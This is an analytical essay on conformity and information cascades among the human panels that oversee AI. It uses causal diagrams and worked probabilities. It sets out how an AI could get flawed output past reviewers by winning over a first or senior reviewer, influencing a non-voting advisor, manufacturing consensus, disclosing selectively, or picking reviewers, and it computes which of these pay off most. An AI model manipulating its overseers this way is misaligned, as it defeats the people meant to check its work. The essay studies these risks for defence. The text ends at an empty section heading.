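# Conformity, authority and group influence among the human overseers of AI

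## Why several people oversee an AI, and what the one-overseer model leaves out

In human oversight of artificial intelligence, people judge what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and have the power to accept it, reject it or send it back. An overseer is a person whose judgment helps decide whether the output or action goes through. Usually several overseers share the work, and those who judge the same item form a panel. Each overseer's recorded judgment, such as approve or reject, is a verdict. An aggregation rule, such as majority or unanimity, turns the verdicts into one decision.

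People on a panel also influence one another. Psychologists have studied this influence for most of a century, and mathematicians long ago worked out the conditions under which a group judges better than its members do. Most formal work on how an AI might manipulate its overseers uses a simpler model with one AI and one human.

### The groups that judge AI

Paid raters shape a language model before the public uses it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters rank the model's answers, and where several raters have ranked the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. Raters do not always work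 alone. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, its researchers answered raters' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75% of the time.

Code reviewers do a similar job later on. Many software teams require someone other than the author to read a change before it enters the shared code, and when an AI wrote the change, the reviewers are overseeing the AI.

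Evaluation teams test a model for dangerous abilities, often before release. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a team of twelve at Google DeepMind ran experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India to find out whether Gemini 3 Pro could change people's beliefs and behaviour. Some of the results went into the model card, the document Google published about the model.

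Committees and boards sit above the evaluators. Since April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees, request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers the company chooses. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate provisions on selecting those reviewers and on their access. Company procedures of this kind served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance.

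Regulators oversee AI themselves, and they can also require others to form panels. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act does this for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily traits. With some exceptions, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The duty begins on 2 December 2027, according to the timetable given with the article.

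### What a second and third opinion buy

The standard argument for asking several people is a calculation from the eighteenth century. Suppose each overseer catches a given flaw 80% of the time and they judge independently. A panel of three that decides by majority catches the flaw if all three see it (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of 89.6%. A panel of five catches it 94.2% of the time, and a panel of seven 96.7%.

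This is a case of the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for voters who all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and who are right or wrong independently of one another. Under those conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

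The benefit of adding overseers depends on their judgments being independent, meaning that knowing whether one overseer got an item right doesn't help you predict whether the next one did. If one person catches the flaw 80% of the time, and the second and third members of a panel repeat the first one's verdict, the panel also catches it 80% of the time, even though the record shows three approvals or three rejections. Secret voting helps but does not guarantee independence, because overseers who never speak to each other may still have read the same misleading document. The strength of their agreement as evidence then depends on how closely their errors match.

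The other condition, competence, can also fail. When each overseer has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%, so adding people makes the majority less likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people who judge well in general probably do worse than a coin toss on some kinds of case, such as a trial where witnesses seem honest but lie. This example is relevant to AI oversight because an AI's account of its own work is also testimony, and often the whole panel reads it.

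Accuracy is only one reason to consult many people. Coyne separates three roles that raters can play. They may extend the designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a degree of authority as representatives of the public. Condorcet's arithmetic fits only the evidence role, and only where the question has a right answer, such as whether a piece of code leaks passwords. There may be no right answer to whether a joke is too cruel, and a split panel on that question could accurately reflect a divided public.

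### The rule that combines the verdicts

Majority rule is one of several ways to combine overseers' votes, and the choice of rule affects both what a panel catches and whom an AI would need to win over. The table compares majority rule with a veto rule, under which a single rejection blocks the item. The figures assume, as before, that each overseer has an 80% chance of catching a flaw, and also that each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound item, again independently.

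| Overseers | Flaws caught, majority | Flaws caught, veto | Sound items blocked, majority | Sound items blocked, veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 99.2% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.97% | 0.9% | 41.0% |

The veto lets almost no bad work through, but it blocks a great deal of good work. It is also harder to corrupt. To get a flawed item past five overseers, an AI must sway all five under a veto, three under majority rule, and perhaps only one if a chair decides after hearing the others.

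Developers sometimes use an aggregation rule without having chosen it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what happens when a developer fits one reward score to the comparisons of raters who disagree. In an idealised case, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the usual fitting method ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn rival. Many developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice and discard the margin. This produces a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win.

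The Copeland and Borda rules can pick different winners from the same rankings. Suppose 51% of raters put answer A first and 49% put it last, while 90% prefer B to C. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, so it wins under Copeland. But its Borda score is only 0.51, against 0.695 for B, which few raters rank last. If two in every hundred raters then move A from first place to last, A loses both contests under Copeland, while its Borda score slips to 0.49 and B stays in front. Whether influencing a few raters is worthwhile therefore depends on the rule, which the raters may never have heard of.

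### Two ways colleagues change a verdict

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) drew a distinction between informational and normative influence that researchers still use. Informational influence is following others because their judgment seems to be evidence about the facts. Normative influence is following others to meet their expectations and avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. A reviewer who thinks "she knows this module, so I have probably misread it" is under informational influence. A reviewer who still believes the code is wrong but approves it to avoid delaying the release is under normative influence.

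The two usually occur together, as Deutsch and Gerard noted, but part of their experiment shows that they can occur separately. Students sat behind partitions and matched the lengths of lines, a task with obvious answers. Lights on a panel supposedly showed what three other students had chosen, but the experimenters controlled them, and on 24 of 36 judgments the lights agreed on a wrong line. Thirteen students who received no further instructions went along with the error 5.92 times on average. Another fifteen, who were told that they belonged to a team and that the most accurate teams would win theatre tickets, went along with it an average of 12.47 times.

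Both sets of students saw the same lights, so the lights gave them the same evidence about the lines. The extra errors most likely came from a wish not to let the team down. Seven of the fifteen students on teams mentioned a feeling of obligation without being asked, compared with none of the thirteen who were not on teams. The samples were small, and people may also trust teammates more than strangers, although these teammates had no track record. The prize was for accuracy, which gave the students a reason to report what they saw, but being on a team still made them less accurate.

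For a panel that oversees an AI, the distinction affects both how to identify the problem and how to fix it. Knowing more about how colleagues reached their verdicts may correct informational influence, but it does little to help an overseer who already knows the right answer and keeps quiet.

### What an AI could gain, and why the models draw one human

Incentive analysis is the study of what a system would gain by influencing some part of the world. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that recommends posts and is scored on clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on next. The program can raise its score by changing those opinions, perhaps with polarising posts that make clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning an agent's incentive to influence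 a variable because doing so helps it reach its goal. They find such incentives by tracing paths through a diagram of causes and effects, and the method extends to several overseers.

In their example, the human is one user with one set of opinions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) also illustrates the method with a single user. Akbulut and colleagues had each participant in their experiments chat with the model alone. They describe manipulation as "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", one that occurs between two parties.

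There are fair reasons to model a single overseer. A recommender often faces one user at a time. RLHF combines many raters' judgments into a single score for the language model, and Halpern and colleagues observe that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common truth. Adding people also complicates the analysis. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a philosophical account of supervision, considers only one supervisor, on the grounds that its analysis of responsibility does not extend easily to several people who share the job. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a model of how long-lived personal AI agents respond to rewards and checks, lists "one principal, one agent" among its limitations, since real deployments involve users, platforms and regulators with conflicting objectives.

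A model with one overseer can show that an AI would gain by changing that person's mind, but it cannot represent who votes first, who can see whose verdict, who outranks whom, or whether two overseers received the same information.

### Persuasion, manipulation and influence without a plan

Some influence on an overseer helps the review, as when an AI changes a reviewer's mind by pointing to a passing test. Akbulut and colleagues call this rational persuasion. It offers facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. They define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

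Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, sorts most proposals into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. On one influential view, manipulation is hidden influence. Peer pressure fits that view poorly, because people commonly count it as manipulation and its targets can hardly miss it. This matters for panels, since an overseer who knows that colleagues will resent a rejection may still give in.

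Panels also make it harder to tell evidence from pressure. Suppose an overseer is truthfully told, "two of your colleagues have already approved this." The statement is relevant evidence if both colleagues checked the work separately, but it is misleading if the second copied the first or if it leaves out a third colleague who rejected the work. A workable test is whether the overseer would still give the statement the same weight after learning how the approvals came about.

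An AI can benefit from group effects among its overseers without intending to. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent, and reserve intent for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how their behaviour serves an objective. A system may have an incentive and never act on it. It may also learn manipulative habits without planning to, because its training rewarded approval and those habits happened to win it. If a senior engineer on a team reads every change first and the others go along, training a coding model on which changes pass will strengthen whatever style that engineer likes, even if the model has no concept of seniority or of a team.

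Five routes to a favourable decision run through an overseer's relations with other people, real or apparent, and a model with a single isolated overseer leaves out all of them:

- Overseers who see earlier verdicts may follow them, so an AI that wins over the first few gets the rest for nothing.
- Overseers may defer to a senior or expert colleague, which makes that colleague's verdict worth far more to the AI than one vote.
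- An AI may surround an overseer with manufactured consensus, agreement that appears to come from many independent people but comes from one source.
- It may practise selective disclosure, giving different overseers different information in order to win a decision that they would have refused had they compared notes.
- A belief that an AI instils in one employee may pass from person to person through an organisation until it reaches overseers who have never dealt with the AI at all.

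## Drawing several overseers in a causal influence diagram

All five routes depend on who can affect whom, which a causal influence diagram can show. The diagram is a graph of an agent's decisions, its goal and the facts between them, with arrows for causal influence. A short test on the graph identifies the people and facts that the AI could have a reason to influence.

### The diagram and the path test

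Everitt and colleagues build the diagram from three kinds of node. A decision node is a choice the agent makes. A utility node is something the agent tries to maximise, and no arrow leaves it. Every other node is a chance node (which they call a structure node), a fact whose value depends on the nodes that point into it and on chance. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it chooses. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point, because a variable cannot be its own cause.

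Suppose an agent could choose how its decision D affects a variable X separately from how D affects everything else. If that choice would affect its total utility U, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. More exactly, let X_d be the value X would take if the agent chose d, and let U(X_d) be the utility that follows when X takes this value while the agent otherwise acts as it really does. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected value of U.

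Finding the candidates takes no calculation. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from D to X and on to U. If no chain leads from D to X, no choice can change X, and if none leads from X to U, changing X gains the agent nothing. They also show that wherever the whole chain exists, some set of probabilities and payoffs makes the incentive real. So "admits" means only that the arrows allow the incentive, and whether it is present depends on those probabilities and payoffs.

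To meet the test, an agent must be able to influence a variable as well as benefit from controlling it. A recommender would benefit from setting the opinions its users held before they saw any posts, but no arrow leads from the posts to those earlier opinions. Likewise, no arrow leads from an AI's actions to an overseer's training or temperament, however much these affect the verdict.

*MONA* (2025), a proposal for training AI agents to look less far ahead, applies the test. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive over every later state and reward. The proposed method scores an action on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, so the incentive covers only the current state, that reward and that approval. If the approval comes from a panel whose members confer before giving it, whatever happens while they confer still lies between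 the action and the score.

### From one overseer to a panel

The smallest oversight diagram is a chain in which the AI's output affects what the overseer believes about it, the belief affects her verdict, and the verdict affects the AI's reward. Another arrow runs into the belief from evidence the overseer gathers alone, such as test results. By the path test, her belief and verdict are possible targets, but her test results are not unless the AI can alter them.

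An incentive to change an overseer's belief is not necessarily dangerous. An AI can change the belief by repairing a bug or by hiding it, and the diagram represents both with the same arrow. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly argues that an AI's incentive to make a human override less likely is by itself no sign of danger, because a well-aligned AI also makes overrides less likely by earning trust. The diagram narrows down where to look, but someone still has to check how the AI is changing the belief.

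Now suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, review each output and the majority decides. Arrows run from the output to each person's belief, from each belief to that person's verdict, from the three verdicts to the panel's decision, and from the decision to the AI's reward. If the AI can write to each reviewer separately, its output has three parts, which makes selective disclosure possible.

The panel's decision is a chance node in this diagram, since the AI does not make it. The aggregation rule is the formula inside that node, such as "approve if at least two members approve". The rule needs its own node only where somebody could change it. An AI that drafts the panel's procedures can change the rule and may have an incentive to do so, while an AI that only submits code has no way to change it, even though a more lenient rule would help it.

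So far the diagram is three copies of the one-overseer diagram, joined at the end. Contact between the overseers adds arrows between the copies. An arrow from Ana's verdict to Ben's belief means that Ben sees how she voted before he makes up his mind. Ana's verdict was already a possible target because it counts towards the majority, but it now has a second path to the reward, through Ben. The diagram also needs new variables, such as the comment Ana leaves with her vote, the order in which the two review, and Ben's trust in her. Each becomes a possible target if the AI can affect it. For instance, an AI could affect Ben's trust by mentioning Ana's past successes in a summary that he reads.

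All three overseers might also consult a fourth person, Dev, a security specialist who has no vote. In the diagram, an arrow runs from the output to Dev's opinion, and arrows run from that opinion to the three overseers' beliefs, which lead to the reward, so Dev passes the path test as the voters do. A colleague who reads the same output but discusses it with nobody on the panel does not pass. An organisation that wants to know whom an AI might try to influence should therefore start with who talks to whom, because a list of voters would leave out people like Dev.

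### Three overseers and one flaw

A small example shows how much the arrows between people can matter. Suppose the AI submits a flawed output, and each of the three overseers approves such an output 20% of the time. If they have no contact, they match the independent panel of three in the jury theorem example, which catches the flaw 89.6% of the time and misses it 10.4% of the time. If the AI persuades Ana, so that she is certain to approve, it needs only one more approval, from Ben or Chloe, and the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%.

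In the next case, Ben and Chloe each copy Ana's verdict half the time, independently of each other, and otherwise judge for themselves. When Ana approves, each of them approves with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. When Ana rejects, each of them approves with probability 0.1, and the flaw gets through only if both do, which has a 1% chance. If the AI has not won Ana over, the panel errs 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 17.6% of the time. If it has, the panel errs 84% of the time.

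The table adds two comparisons: winning over Ben instead of Ana, and a veto rule in place of the majority. Each figure is the chance that the flawed output gets through.

| Panel | Nobody won over | Ana won over | Ben won over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no contact | 10.4% | 36% | 36% |
| Majority, Ben and Chloe copy Ana half the time | 17.6% | 84% | 28% |
| Veto, no contact | 0.8% | 4% | 4% |
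| Veto, Ben and Chloe copy Ana half the time | 7.2% | 36% | 12% |

Copying raises the panel's error rate even when the AI influences nobody. A manager who tracked individual error rates would not notice, because each person's rate stays the same. Ben still approves 20% of flawed outputs, whether he judges them himself or copies Ana. Winning Ana over becomes far more useful to the AI. Winning Ben over becomes slightly less useful under majority rule, because the AI still needs one more approval, and Ana and Chloe now tend to reject the same outputs. Copying also makes the veto much weaker. When Ben and Chloe copy Ana, an AI that wins her over gets past a veto as often as it would get past a majority vote of independent overseers after winning over one of them.

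The contrast is even starker in Dev's case. If the three voters ignore one another, each follows Dev's opinion half the time, and Dev also wrongly clears a flaw 20% of the time, the panel errs 15.2% of the time. Winning over one voter raises this to 32%, and winning over Dev, who has no vote, raises it to 64.8%.

The figure of half the time is arbitrary, and real people copy more when they are unsure, rather than at random. They may be right to do so. In a longer line of reviewers, such sensible copying can grow into an information cascade.

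### Rounds instead of loops

In the example, influence goes only from Ana to Ben. Colleagues who talk to each other influence each other, and drawing that directly would require an arrow from Ana's belief to Ben's and another one back. The two arrows would form a loop, which the definition forbids.

Epidemiologists met the same difficulty with infectious disease. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, consider two people who might give each other the flu. The two people's outcomes at the end of the season are simultaneous, so neither can cause the other and no arrow should join them. Ogburn and VanderWeele instead give each person a node for every day of a 180-day season and draw arrows only from one day to later ones. The time step has to be short enough that finer differences in timing would not change who infects whom.

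A panel's diagram unrolls in the same way. Ana, Ben and Chloe each have one belief after reading the output individually, another after the first round of discussion, and a third after the second round. Every arrow points forward in time. A day is a good time step if they exchange written comments once a day, but if they talk in a meeting, each contribution may need its own step.

Unrolling the diagram over time also adds targets. Suppose Ana likes the output at first and tells Ben so, then finds the flaw overnight and votes to reject. Her vote is sound, but Ben's may still reflect her first impression. That impression has a path to the reward that does not pass through her final verdict. A diagram with one belief per person cannot show this path.

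Discussion among overseers quickly increases the number of paths from the output to the reward. If three overseers each listen only to themselves, there are three paths. If each listens to all three through two rounds of discussion, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the AI also answers questions between rounds, it makes several decisions, but the path test covers only one. The standard workaround, which Everitt and colleagues mention, is to assume a policy for the AI's later replies and analyse one reply at a time.

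### How influence passes between colleagues

Ogburn and VanderWeele study what statisticians call interference, where treating one person affects another person's outcome. They separate three mechanisms, which also apply to a panel if the "treatment" is what the AI tells an overseer and the "outcome" is a verdict.

In direct interference, the treatment itself reaches the other person. The paper's example is a patient who sees a nutritionist and passes the advice on at home. On a panel, Ana might forward the AI's summary to Ben, and it may sway him even if she votes to reject.

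In contagion, an effect reaches the second person through the first person's outcome, as when a vaccine protects a family by keeping one member from catching the disease. Here, Ben approves because Ana approved, and he would have voted differently if the AI had failed to convince her.

The remaining mechanism, allocational interference, occurs when people are put into groups and each person's outcome depends on who else is in the group. For example, how much pupils learn depends on their classmates. Similarly, Ben may speak freely when he reviews with Chloe but keep quiet when he reviews with his manager. An AI that assigns its own work to reviewers, or suggests who should review it, could therefore benefit from choosing the group without telling any reviewer anything misleading.

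Telling the mechanisms apart matters because a remedy for one can leave the others in place. Hiding Ana's verdict from Ben stops him from copying it, but he still receives the summary she forwarded. Neither hiding verdicts nor controlling documents helps if the AI picks the panel.

However, the label can depend on which variables the diagram includes. Ogburn and VanderWeele describe a household where one person takes cooking classes and both end up eating better. If the outcome is diet, this is contagion, because one person's diet has changed the other's. If the outcome is cholesterol, it is direct interference, because one person's cholesterol doesn't affect the other's. Likewise, when Ana comes to believe in an output and argues for it, a diagram that includes only verdicts shows a direct arrow from the AI's message to Ben, while one that includes beliefs shows contagion.

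Vaccine research describes another effect that is easy to overlook on a panel. Some vaccines don't prevent infection but make an infected person less likely to pass it on. On a panel, an AI can have the opposite effect by making an overseer more likely to spread her view. Suppose Ana would have approved anyway, but the AI gives her a fluent argument that she repeats to Ben. The argument changes Ben's verdict but not hers. An auditor who checked only whether the AI had changed each overseer's verdict would find nothing wrong with Ana's. Estimating such effects from real verdicts is much harder than drawing them in a diagram, and requires at least a record of who acted first.

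### Overseers as players

So far Ana, Ben and Chloe have been chance nodes, each responding to what they see with fixed probabilities. Real overseers want to be right, to finish early and to stay on good terms with their colleagues. They also adjust their behavior to what they expect others to do.

Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, provide tools for drawing several overseers in one diagram. In their causal games, every player has decision nodes and utility nodes, and a missing arrow into a decision node shows what the player does not know when deciding. In one example, a firm's automated hiring system receives an applicant's education but not their temperament (whether they work hard), so the diagram has no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. To solve a game, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would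 gain by changing strategy alone.

In a two-person game, Ana and Ben have both noticed a flaw in an AI's output, which is blocked only if both object. If both object, each gains 1. An overseer who objects alone annoys everyone and loses 2, and one who stays silent gets 0. If neither player randomizes, there are two equilibria: both object, or both stay silent. If Ana thinks Ben will object with probability p, she expects p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2 from objecting, which is above zero only if p is more than two-thirds. An AI that lowers her estimate from 70% to 60% therefore silences her, although she is as sure of the flaw as before. This is normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, and the AI exerts it by changing what Ana believes about Ben.

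A diagram of chance nodes could include Ana's estimate of Ben as a variable, but the modeller would then have to guess how she responds to it. In the game, the modeller can derive her response from what she wants.

Dividing decisions into rounds cannot remove the circular dependence between strategies in a game. Ana's best strategy depends on Ben's and his depends on hers, even if they vote at the same instant and never speak. Hammond and colleagues represent this by adding a node for the rule behind each decision and allowing the links between these nodes to be circular. The drawback is that a game may have several equilibria. In the example, the flawed output fails in one equilibrium and passes in the other, with the same people and the same payoffs. A question about the AI's incentives therefore has to take a form such as "would this change raise the AI's payoff in every equilibrium?"

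The path test assumes a single decision, so it can't be applied directly to a game, which has several. Fixing the overseers' strategies turns their decisions back into chance nodes, and the test applies again. Treating strategies as fixed is reasonable for paid raters who judge thousands of items and never learn how the AI is behaving. It is less reasonable for a standing committee, whose members may start to discount an AI's arguments once they notice that it always approaches the chair first.

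Games also need more information, which Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) list in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*. Every kind of game requires the players' utilities. If overseers vote at the same time, a simple table of payoffs is enough, but if later ones hear earlier verdicts, the model must contain the order of moves and what each person knows at each point. If Ana is unsure whether Ben tends to object, the model must also contain her beliefs about that. Vonk and colleagues report that practical applications of causal games remain limited. An organisation will seldom know how much its reviewers stand to lose by objecting alone, so it is sensible to start with chance nodes and add a game where overseers plainly watch one another.

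### When the humans want different things

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) describes another family of models with several humans, but these deal with a different problem. One AI serves several people with private preferences. It infers what each person wants from what they do, and acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. With one human, both sides gain if the AI learns that person's true preferences, but with several, each may gain by exaggerating theirs to pull the compromise towards the outcome they favour.

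Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, rules out a general solution. Roughly, any procedure that never rewards such exaggeration must either leave the choice to one person, allow only two outcomes, or pick at random among procedures of those kinds. Fickinger and colleagues avoid this limit by having people reveal their preferences through work that benefits them directly, so that pretending to want something else means doing work that benefits them less. When three people vote on three options and voting brings no direct benefit, a third of the possible preferences give a voter reason to misreport. The share falls to a ninth when the direct benefit matters as much to the voter as the AI's later action.

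Whether a person benefits from being honest with an AI can also depend on what the other humans want. In an earlier paper also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) simulated two people showing an AI what they wanted on a small grid. The second person did best by being honest when the two people's wishes partly overlapped, but did better by misleading the AI when the first cared only about something the second didn't care about.

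In these games the humans manipulate an AI whose only goal is to help. The panel diagrams concern the opposite danger, that the AI manipulates the humans. Ana, Ben and Chloe may agree on what counts as a flaw and differ only in what they have seen and whom they listen to. Both problems can occur together, for instance among raters who judge whether a joke is too cruel. A model of such a panel would need separate goals for the overseers as well as arrows between them.

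### What the graph cannot measure

Two panels can share a graph and still give an AI incentives of very different strength. Suppose Ben and Chloe copy Ana one time in a hundred instead of half the time. The graph is unchanged, but the flaw now gets through 10.6% of the time if the AI wins over nobody and 37.3% of the time if it wins over Ana. Winning her over gains the AI about 27 percentage points, compared with 66 when they copy her half the time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results need no numbers and so cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

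Clark values an attempt to influence the people who can override an AI as the chance of success times the gain, minus what the AI gives up by trying, minus the chance of provoking a response times the extra loss from that response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt to influence Ana has an even chance of working, uses resources worth 10 points to the AI, and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a backlash that would lose it 50 points. On the panel that copies her half the time, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 66.4 − 10 − 5, or about 18 points. On the panel that hardly ever copies her, it is worth about −2, so an AI that weighed the odds would not try. The path test misses this difference because it gives the same answer for both panels.

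*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models one person who repeatedly takes advice from an AI. In each round the AI gives either its most helpful answer or a flattering one, which earns slightly less immediate approval but builds influence for later. It keeps flattering until its influence reaches a level that depends on its patience, meaning how much it values future rounds. On a scale where 1 would amount to deciding for the person, influence levels off at a third when patience is 0.6, at eight-ninths when it is 0.9, and at about 0.99 when it is 0.99. The graph is the same in all three cases. This suggests that an AI has a stronger influence on reviewers who work with it for years than on raters who see it once.

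A more basic limit is that whoever draws the diagram has to know where the arrows go. Everitt and colleagues point out that designers often know this, because many causal links follow from how they built the agent and its objective. That reasoning doesn't apply to links between people. A company knows which scores feed into its AI's training, but it may not know that Chloe always asks Dev before she votes, because no engineer designed that habit. Links between people also change. Ben may stop following Ana after she misses something serious, and causal diagrams are poor at showing relationships that shift over time.

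Leaving out a real arrow is worse than drawing a superfluous one. A superfluous arrow causes a false alarm, because the path test flags a target that the AI cannot use, whereas a missing arrow can lead the test to clear the easiest target, someone like Dev. It therefore makes sense to draw doubtful arrows and remove them only when there is evidence against them.

### Cutting a path out of the objective

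If an AI gains by influencing the links between overseers, its designers could try to stop rewarding it for that. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) set out a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what state would be good for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it, as with a person's political beliefs. They train the agent only on the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. They do this by computing the reward as though that part had developed as it would have under some default action.

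In their simplest illustration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1, and the short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as though the person were still standing there. Pushing the person then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because the method removes only its incentive to cause the fall.

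For the panel, designers might treat Ana's influence on her colleagues as delicate. The AI would get credit for her vote, but the calculation would use the verdicts Ben and Chloe would give if nobody had won her over. If they copy her half the time, winning Ana over would then raise the AI's calculated chance of approval from 17.6% to 32%, instead of to 84%. This removes 52 of the 66 percentage points the AI could gain through her, and the remaining 14 come from her own vote.

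Deciding which paths to forbid is the hard part. Designers cannot declare the overseers' beliefs delicate, because every path from the output to the reward runs through them. An AI trained that way would have no reason to do good work, since good work also earns its reward by changing what overseers believe. Forbidding only the arrows between people is more promising, but those arrows carry evidence as well as pressure. Ana may tell Ben that a test covers the case he was worried about, or she may tell him that everyone is tired of waiting. To block the pressure and keep the evidence, the diagram needs separate nodes for what Ben has learned about the output and what he feels his colleagues expect. The obstacles that Farquhar and colleagues list for their method include observing states such as beliefs, finding the right graph, and making the ethical choice of what to treat as delicate.

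The designers also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set it: simulate what a trusted policy would have led to, predict how the delicate part would normally develop, or keep that part fixed as it was at the start. The choice affects the incentive to win Ana over. If the designers calculate the reward as though her colleagues had never heard from her, winning her over raises the chance of approval from 10.4% to 36%, a gain of about 26 points. If the default is instead that they heard her uninfluenced verdict, the gain is about 14 points.

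The calculation is also hard to test on a real panel. Ana's verdict affects the decision through her own vote, a path the designers want to keep, and through her influence on her colleagues, a path they want to cut. To measure the permitted effect alone, they would have to know how the panel would decide if Ana voted as though the AI had won her over while her colleagues responded as though it had not. No single review can show this, because in any one review the AI either wins Ana over or doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond one-step effects, experiments generally cannot identify quantities of this kind, though a simulation can under added assumptions. The example above gives exact answers only because it assumes how often people copy.

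Removing the incentive may also leave the harm in place. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a simulated recommender whose users grew fonder of whatever it showed them. The method slowed the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. They call a system stable if unmotivated actions are unlikely to do damage, and their method is safe only for stable systems. A panel whose members copy one another is not very stable. Even if its AI had no reason to exploit Ana's influence, a flawed output that happened to please her would still get through 84% of the time.

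## Following colleagues' verdicts

When overseers give their verdicts one after another and treat earlier verdicts as evidence, a large panel can end up judging hardly better than its first few members. Yet if Ana has approved an output before Ben reviews it, he would be foolish to ignore her verdict, since she presumably saw something in the output's favour.

### How a cascade forms

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently explained why people follow others' decisions. In the model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has private evidence and knows what the earlier people decided, but not what evidence they had. An information cascade is a run of identical verdicts in which later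 people rationally ignore their own evidence.

Suppose several judges review an AI's output in turn, and the output is equally likely to be flawed or sound. Each judge's signal is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and every judge wants only to be right. A judge who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own signal.

The first judge has only her own signal, so she follows it, and everyone can infer it from her verdict. If she approves and the second judge's signal is also favourable, he approves too. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels hers, and he breaks the tie by following his own signal and rejecting. Either way, his verdict also reveals his signal.

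If the second judge approves, the third sees two approvals. Even if her own signal is unfavourable, the favourable ones outnumber it two to one, which leaves a 70% chance that the output is sound. She therefore approves whatever her signal is. The fourth judge learns nothing from her approval, because she would have given it anyway. He is in the same position as she was, so he also approves, and so does everyone after him.

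If the first two judges disagree, their signals cancel out and the third judge is in the same position as the first. A cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two. From a tie, the next two judges are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. A split restores the tie, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%, however many judges there are. A cascade has started after two judges 58% of the time, after four judges 82%, and after ten judges 99%.

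How judges break ties affects how often a wrong cascade occurs. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a judge who finds a tie flips a coin. Some approvals then come from judges whose own signals were unfavourable, and later judges cannot tell these approvals from the rest. When signals are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a 24.7% chance of a wrong cascade.

### What the line loses

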